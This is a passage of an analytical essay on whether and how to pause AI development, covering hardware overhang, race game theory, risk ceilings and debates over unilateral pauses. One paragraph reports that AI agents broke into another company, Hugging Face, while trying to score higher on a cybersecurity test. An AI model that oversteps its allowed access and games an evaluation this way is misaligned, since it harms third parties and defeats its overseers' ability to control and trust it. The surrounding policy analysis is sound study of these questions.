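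Nobody planned the slowdown in nuclear power as a pause. American utilities had already cut back their orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Federal regulators never banned new reactors, and other countries went on building them. After American construction resumed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the two new reactors were finished about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because the industry had lost much of its experience. Italy went further and closed its last reactors in 1990, after a referendum.

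Nuclear power is the best evidence for wolajacy's view, since it shows that a useful technology can stall for a generation without a formal ban. But utilities could do without new reactors fairly easily by burning coal and gas, and superintelligence may have no comparable substitute. Strong demand can also revive a stalled industry. In *yams s shortform*, the forum writer yams mentions recent attempts to build and restart nuclear plants to supply data centres.

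The two pauses that ended on purpose were narrow, and the people running them had a definite task to finish and did not have to wait for proof of safety. This gives some support to Munthe's idea of setting exit conditions in advance. But three cases are too few to estimate the probability that an AI pause would become permanent. The biologists at Asilomar also had an easier problem, because they could start with weakened organisms and see what happened. An AI pause would affect far more money and would probably need enforcement across borders.

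### A jump when the pause ends

A pause on building AI can make its eventual launch more dangerous if the inputs, such as chips, keep improving in the meantime. A hardware overhang exists when developers are not yet making full use of cheap, powerful chips. *Beliefs and state of mind into 2025* gives this as the major reason against an immediate pause, arguing that a pause would probably restrict software but not hardware, and would not improve safety enough to compensate.

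Suppose that each year chips become 1.4 times as powerful for the same money, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result. Over a five-year pause, chips would improve about 5.4-fold and algorithms 32-fold, so a developer with the same budget could then train a system with about 172 times as much effective computing power. Without the pause, effective computing power would have grown about 2.8-fold a year, and researchers could have studied the systems in between.

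Without those systems, researchers lose the chance to find a problem in a weaker model before it appears in a stronger one, and society has less time to adapt, which is one of Carlsmith's concerns. In the earlier example, ten years of research lowered the launch risk from 10% to 8%. If an abrupt restart added three percentage points, the risk would be 11%, higher than if there had been no delay.

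McAleese adds that cheap hardware would allow more groups to build superintelligence, and in his worst case anyone could build it on a personal computer. Small teams may have no safety staff and would be harder for inspectors to notice than a few large laboratories.

Better algorithms also make a pause harder to enforce. Carlsmith expects restrictions on computing power to work better than restrictions on algorithms, because inspectors can find large data centres more easily than they can monitor ideas. But as algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes the restrictions becomes more useful. If the computing power needed for a given task halves each year, after ten years a hidden data centre could do that task with about a thousandth of the computing power it originally required. A limit on computing power would therefore have to get stricter every year, and would eventually affect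 ordinary computers.

The strongest reply is that hardware would improve more slowly during a pause. Much of the investment in new chips comes from AI companies, and yams argues that AI progress has sped up chip manufacture so much that the overhang argument is now almost indefensible. A pause that removed this investment might leave the world with fewer and weaker chips than it would otherwise have.

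This argument is persuasive about new chips in a long pause that investors expect to last. It is weaker for a short pause, since manufacturers would probably keep building for the restart, and it does not apply to existing chips or to algorithms that researchers can improve cheaply. It also implies that critics can predict either a large hardware overhang or a permanent pause, but not both at full strength. If a pause would destroy investment, as wolajacy expects, the overhang should be small. If hardware would keep improving quickly, restarting should be easy, and the pause is unlikely to be permanent.

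Governments could reduce the overhang by restricting chip production and large-scale algorithm research as well as training. McAleese thinks slowing hardware progress might help but would be difficult, because chipmakers have strong reasons to improve their products. He thinks it would be more feasible to let only trustworthy organisations use large amounts of computing power. Governments could instead let leading laboratories buy more hardware to stay ahead of smaller teams, but this might bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time for alignment.

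Ending the pause gradually would also help. Under a cap like the one Koh and Sanguanmoo propose, regulators could let effective computing power double once a year and test the new systems before each increase. Developers would then take about seven and a half years to use the full 172-fold improvement accumulated during a five-year pause. A government that intends to restart safely therefore has to plan for more than twelve years of restrictions, and it should calculate background risk over the whole period.

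## Waiting when rivals may not wait

A society that waits can usually launch later, but only if nobody else launches first. A company that pauses to study its system may find that a competitor has already released a similar one. Whatever the company then learns about the danger comes too late to affect whether such a system is released.

In the earlier example, success was worth 100 and catastrophe −300. Launching now was worth 20, and waiting with a 25% chance of learning whether the technology is dangerous was worth 31.5. Suppose a less careful rival might launch during the wait, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. Its launch would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. If *o* is the chance that the rival launches first, waiting is worth

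31.5(1 − *o*) − 20*o* = 31.5 − 51.5*o*,

which is more than 20 only if *o* is below 11.5/51.5, or about 22%. Five rivals that each have an independent 5% chance of launching first are already slightly too many.

The limit rises to about 57% if the society is certain to learn the truth by waiting, and falls to 8% if the chance of learning is only 10%. It also depends on how careful the rival is and how good its success would be. If the rival is as careful as the society and its success would be just as good for everyone, its launch is worth 20, the same as launching now, so the risk of losing the race is no reason to hurry. But a government might value an equally careful rival's success at only 50, because it expects the rival to misuse its power. The rival's launch is then worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 300 = −20, and the limit is again 22%.

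Launching first also has to stop the rival from launching, or at least protect people if the rival does launch. Suppose it does neither, and the two risks are independent. The chance that both launches go well is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, so launching first is worth 56 − 132 = −76, which is much worse than letting the rival launch alone.

### Mistrust and the prisoner's dilemma

Two developers can end up racing even if both would rather wait. Suppose each thinks its own launch carries a 20% risk and the other's carries 30%. If the other is sure to wait, waiting is worth 31.5 and launching is worth 20. If the other is about to launch, waiting is worth −20, while hurrying gives an even chance of being first and is worth 0 on average. Each should therefore wait only if it thinks there is at least a 63% chance that the other will too. Here, a promise to wait is enough to prevent the race if both sides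 believe it.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harder problem, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A believable promise to wait from one side then only makes racing more tempting for the other. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the winner gets a large enough private prize, such as profit or military power, on top of the shared benefits. If both developers would be equally likely to win after waiting, the prize has to be worth more than about 26.

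Companies sometimes stop without waiting for others. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had to pause training after its AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A pause after a frightening accident is weak evidence that a company would hold back when nothing has gone wrong and a competitor is close behind.

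### Why greater danger may not stop a race

It seems natural that a bigger shared danger should make everyone more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it need not. Two players compete to launch AGI. Whoever launches first pays a cost *I* and has a probability π of winning a prize *V*, while the other player gets nothing. If the launch fails, it ruins both of them, at a cost of *D* each. Launching first is therefore worth

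π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and coming second is worth −(1 − π)*D*. The expected cost of ruin is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Launching first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/π, no matter how large *D* is.

The table uses an 80% chance of success and a launch cost of 10.

| Who decides | Smallest prize worth launching for, if ruin costs each player 300 | The same, if ruin costs each player 3,000 |
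|---|---|---|
| A player whose rival will otherwise launch | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| A player with no rival | 87.5 | 762.5 |
| A planner who counts both players' losses | 162.5 | 1,512.5 |

Tan calls the gap between the first two rows the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 50 and ruin means a loss of 300, launching first is worth −30. A player with no rival would not launch, but a player in a race will, because coming second is worth −60. A worse catastrophe widens the region without making anyone in the race more cautious.

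The cancellation holds only if the rival is certain to launch. Suppose the rival launches with probability *o*, and both players get 0 if nobody launches. Waiting is then worth −60*o*, which is better than the −30 from launching if *o* is below 50%. If ruin is worth −3,000, launching is worth −570 and waiting is worth −600*o*, so waiting is better if *o* is below 95%. Greater danger therefore strongly deters launching unless each player is almost sure that the other will launch.

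Tan accepts that the model describes a race already under way. In an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, the race has not yet started, and cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment outweighs the benefit of being first. Tan's model also omits the value of the option to wait, which Tan leaves to later research, so it can't show that two players who were both holding back would stop doing so.

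Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race by itself. This holds if each side still expects the others to launch. But a disaster might also make each side expect the others to hesitate, and then its effect on the perceived danger would matter a great deal.

#### The saviour's trap

Greater danger can speed up a race if each player believes it is the more careful one. Suppose a player thinks its own launch has an 80% chance of going well and its rival's has a 70% chance. If ruin means a loss of 300, launching first has an added benefit of 0.1 × 300 = 30, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This premium is enough to justify launching even if the prize is worthless, and it rises to 300 if the loss is 3,000. Both players can reason this way, although they can't both be the safer one.

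Tan cites Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as people who have used this justification for building AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, denies that Anthropic's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says it means setting an example that competitors feel pressure to copy, which works better when Anthropic is ahead. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so the strategy has at least part of the drawback that Tan describes.

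#### Changing the payoffs

Tan proposes making a dangerous launch more expensive by requiring developers to post collateral, which they would lose if they launched without independent safety certification. In the example, collateral of 150 would raise the smallest prize worth racing for from 12.5 to 50. Raising it to the planner's threshold would take 600, twice what one player would lose in ruin, and Tan concedes that no company or country could post that much against a global catastrophe.

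The required sum may be smaller than this. In Tan's formula, the developer loses the money only if the system turns out to be misaligned. Under the rule as described, a developer that launches without a certificate always loses it, so 120 would be enough. Developers still could not afford the required sum if the cost of ruin were enormous.

Another proposal is to share the prize. If the winner and loser split it equally, neither has any reason to hurry. Matching the planner's threshold requires giving the loser 46% of the prize if the loss from ruin is 300, and almost 50% if it is 3,000. Such a deal would be hard to enforce, because Tan assumes that whoever builds AGI first will dominate everyone else, and a winner that powerful could refuse to share.

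Monitoring helps while both sides are far from launching, because a country that can see its rival is years away has no reason to rush. But it may do harm near the end, because a country that sees its rival about to launch may launch first with an unsafe system. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

A developer with a lead can delay somewhat without letting a rival get ahead. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether the developer can use that time to keep the danger below a fixed limit. A regulator might want to promise both a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a maximum delay for each stage of AI development. These promises conflict because the developer can meet a strict cap only after enough safety research, and nobody knows how productive that research is.

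Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level arrives in a country or worldwide. The group's worked example covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so Gan allows each stage to arrive at most 12 months late. The cap is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

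Without any safety research, the hazard from operating the final model would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research would have to halve it 5.8 times. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the work takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the hazard cap and the limit on delay.

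A longer lead makes the promises easier to keep. By the same calculation, research would have to be at least 72% as productive as assumed with a permitted delay of six months, but only 41% as productive with one of two years.

#### Learning first, then catching up

The 57% is a minimum that ignores the computing power needed to develop the models. Gan's practical plan, "learn-then-replay", gets fairly close to it. For a year, the company devotes all its computing power to safety research and doesn't improve its models. It then follows the original development schedule a year late.

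This works because computing power keeps growing during the year. If it doubles every six months, the company has four times as much at each stage as it would have had on the original schedule. Capability research that would have needed half of its computing power now needs only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety research.

The plan meets both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed under the assumed productivity. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. If research is as productive as assumed, a version of the plan with 7.5 months of learning reduces the loss to only 4.1% of the five-year value.

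These results favour a short delay much more than most of the earlier examples did, mainly because safety research works so fast. At its usual share of computing power, it removes 8.3% of all later hazard every month, or about 64% a year. The earlier examples often used 10% a year, far below Gan's rate. At 10%, the company could not meet the cap within 30 months.

Gan says the inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates from data. The 8.3% comes from the group's judgment that a system of independent safety reviews would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which Gan treats as equivalent to a 12-month pause. The cap is set relative to the 75% risk, so lowering both in proportion doesn't change the minimum productivity. But if full speed carried only a 10% risk and the cap stayed the same, the minimum productivity would fall from 57% to about 21%.

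A more practical problem is that the company would serve no customers for 30 months. The model assumes that the company keeps doubling its computing power during this time, but without income the company would struggle to pay for that. If investors stopped funding new data centres, as wolajacy expects in a pause, the company could not catch up so easily. The model also assumes that the rival's timing is fixed, although the rival might speed up when it saw the leader stop, or agree to slow down too.

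### What a slowdown would buy

In his September essay, Amodei suggests that delaying critical levels of AI capability to allow another year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

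In his November essay, he supports a slowdown but calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. That condition makes waiting harder to justify. If a rival's success is worth 0 instead of 100, and its launch has a 30% chance of catastrophe, the expected value of the launch is −90. The highest acceptable chance of losing the race then falls from 22% to about 9%.

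#### Six weeks or three days

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also delayed its own work. According to the passage from Amodei's essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy it. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

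In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that, because Anthropic's other research continues, the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low.

Six weeks is a rough measure of what Anthropic may lose in the race, while two or three days is how much time everyone else gains. The delay was mainly meant to make one company's next model safer and harder to steal, which neither figure measures. If it achieves that, it could be worthwhile even though it barely slows AI progress.

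Limiting the use of new models for AI research would have a larger effect. Amodei suggests that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, though he stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait as an experiment. Continuing it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

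Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September, after temporary changes of pace, that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A delay that one company chooses for itself is hard for others to rely on, because they can't know when it will end or whether it will happen again.

#### An early pause and an international deal

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would allow more time and show China that the United States was serious, while American negotiators tried hard to reach an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing and try to slow China down.

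Lifland and Amodei disagree largely about how long safety will take. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and relies much less on international coordination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. This seems fair, but Lifland's "many years" is also a judgment, because nobody has measured how quickly safety research works.

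Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that safe development depends on progress in safety, the ability to judge how dangerous a system is, and the ability to hold back. He points out that anyone who admits that restraint might be necessary for survival, but refuses to consider it, has in effect decided that where it is necessary, "our plan is to die".

This is a strong argument for being able to stop, but it doesn't show that any particular attempt would succeed. Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within a country than between countries. An international agreement would have one important advantage, since advanced AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. But a badly designed agreement might let an authoritarian government take the lead, or provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. He still thinks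 a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold back a good deal as AI became more powerful.

### Should one company stop alone?

Debates about pausing AI are often about a pause that no participant has proposed. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes that the United States and China pause together, but an opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead, as though the United States would pause alone. The supporter replies that the objections worth discussing are that China might refuse, or might agree and then secretly cheat.

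Some people want companies to stop on their own, and Alexander argued against them in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He describes it as a call for companies, their employees and even whole countries to stop work on dangerous AI whether or not they expect others to continue.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises the case against SURA. The argument is that a global pause would be the best plan but probably won't happen, so many of the futures in which humanity survives are ones where careful companies reach superintelligence without a pause. Those futures become less likely if the people most worried about safety leave those companies, or if the companies drop out. Mowshowitz thinks the argument holds for extreme versions of SURA, but expects reasonable versions to help even if a global pause fails,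 for example because public resignations draw attention to the danger.

The disagreement depends a lot on what happens if one company stops and no others do. In the example, if a company stops for good and the others continue, a rival launches. Stopping for good is therefore better than launching only if the chance that the others stop too is above 78%.

Irving objects that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea rather than a conditional pause, which ends if others don't follow. If the company can always resume in time to launch first, the worst result of stopping is the 18 from waiting without learning anything. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance that the others will stop is above about 15%. But if the company also has a one in five chance of falling too far behind before it resumes, the chance that the others will stop must be at least 45%.

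A conditional pause is therefore much easier to justify, although it may be harder to carry out. Irving himself points out that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was influencing others, and companies rarely act on evidence like that. A rival might say it had paused but continue small experiments, or reduce its training without stopping. The company also has to convince rivals that it will resume if they don't stop, because otherwise they could keep going while it waits.

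#### Racing in order to be careful

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises Alexander's fallback plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). Under that plan, safety-minded companies would get as far ahead as possible, then use their lead to make their systems safer and release them just before a rival catches up. Buterin thinks this is effectively an ordinary race, because people who consider themselves the good side would still be hurrying to build something dangerous. The plan is a clear example of Tan's saviour's trap.

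There is a real difference if the companies use their lead to work on safety, but Amodei puts the gap between American companies at a few months at most. In Gan's example, even a year was enough only if safety research worked very quickly. A company that had won a race by going fast would also have to slow down when its rivals were closest and the commercial rewards were greatest.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. So Alexander and his critics agree about the best outcome. They disagree about what a careful company should do while there is no agreement to pause, and about how much its choice affects the chance of getting one.

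Anthropic concluded in a report quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree. A summary by Fudan University adds that the laboratories would have to pause under the same conditions, with effective verification. This is a good reason to want an agreement, but every company could also use it as an excuse to wait for the others to go first.

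### Agreement, verification and a lead

Coordination makes a rival less likely to race. Verification helps a developer find out if the rival races anyway, and a lead gives the developer time to respond. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a rival will try to launch while the developer waits. The developer has a 25% chance of noticing in time, and if it notices, a 50% chance of still being able to launch first. The result is worth 18 if the developer launches first and −20 if the rival does. The table shows what each improvement adds, assuming the same 25% chance of learning as before.

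| What changes | Value of waiting | Better than launching now, at 20? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8 | No |
| A longer lead: 90% chance of launching first after noticing | 14.3 | No |
| Better verification: 90% chance of noticing | 17.7 | No |
| Both of these | 23.2 | Yes |
| An agreement: the chance that the rival races falls to 20% | 22.2 | Yes |
| All three | 27.4 | Yes |

Verification and a lead are worth much more together than separately, because a developer needs time to act on a warning, and a lead is hard to use if nobody can see what the rival is doing. The agreement helps most by itself in this example, but that assumes the rival mostly complies. Without verification, a government might sign and continue in secret, which would leave the chance of a race close to 40%.

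An agreement can also last longer than a lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need perhaps a year to catch up if American progress stopped. That might be enough time for Gan's plan or for the shorter pauses in Bostrom's model, but it is far less than the recommended wait of 38 years that Binder's formula gives for a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year. If safety research is that slow, a developer can get the time it needs only if its rivals wait too.
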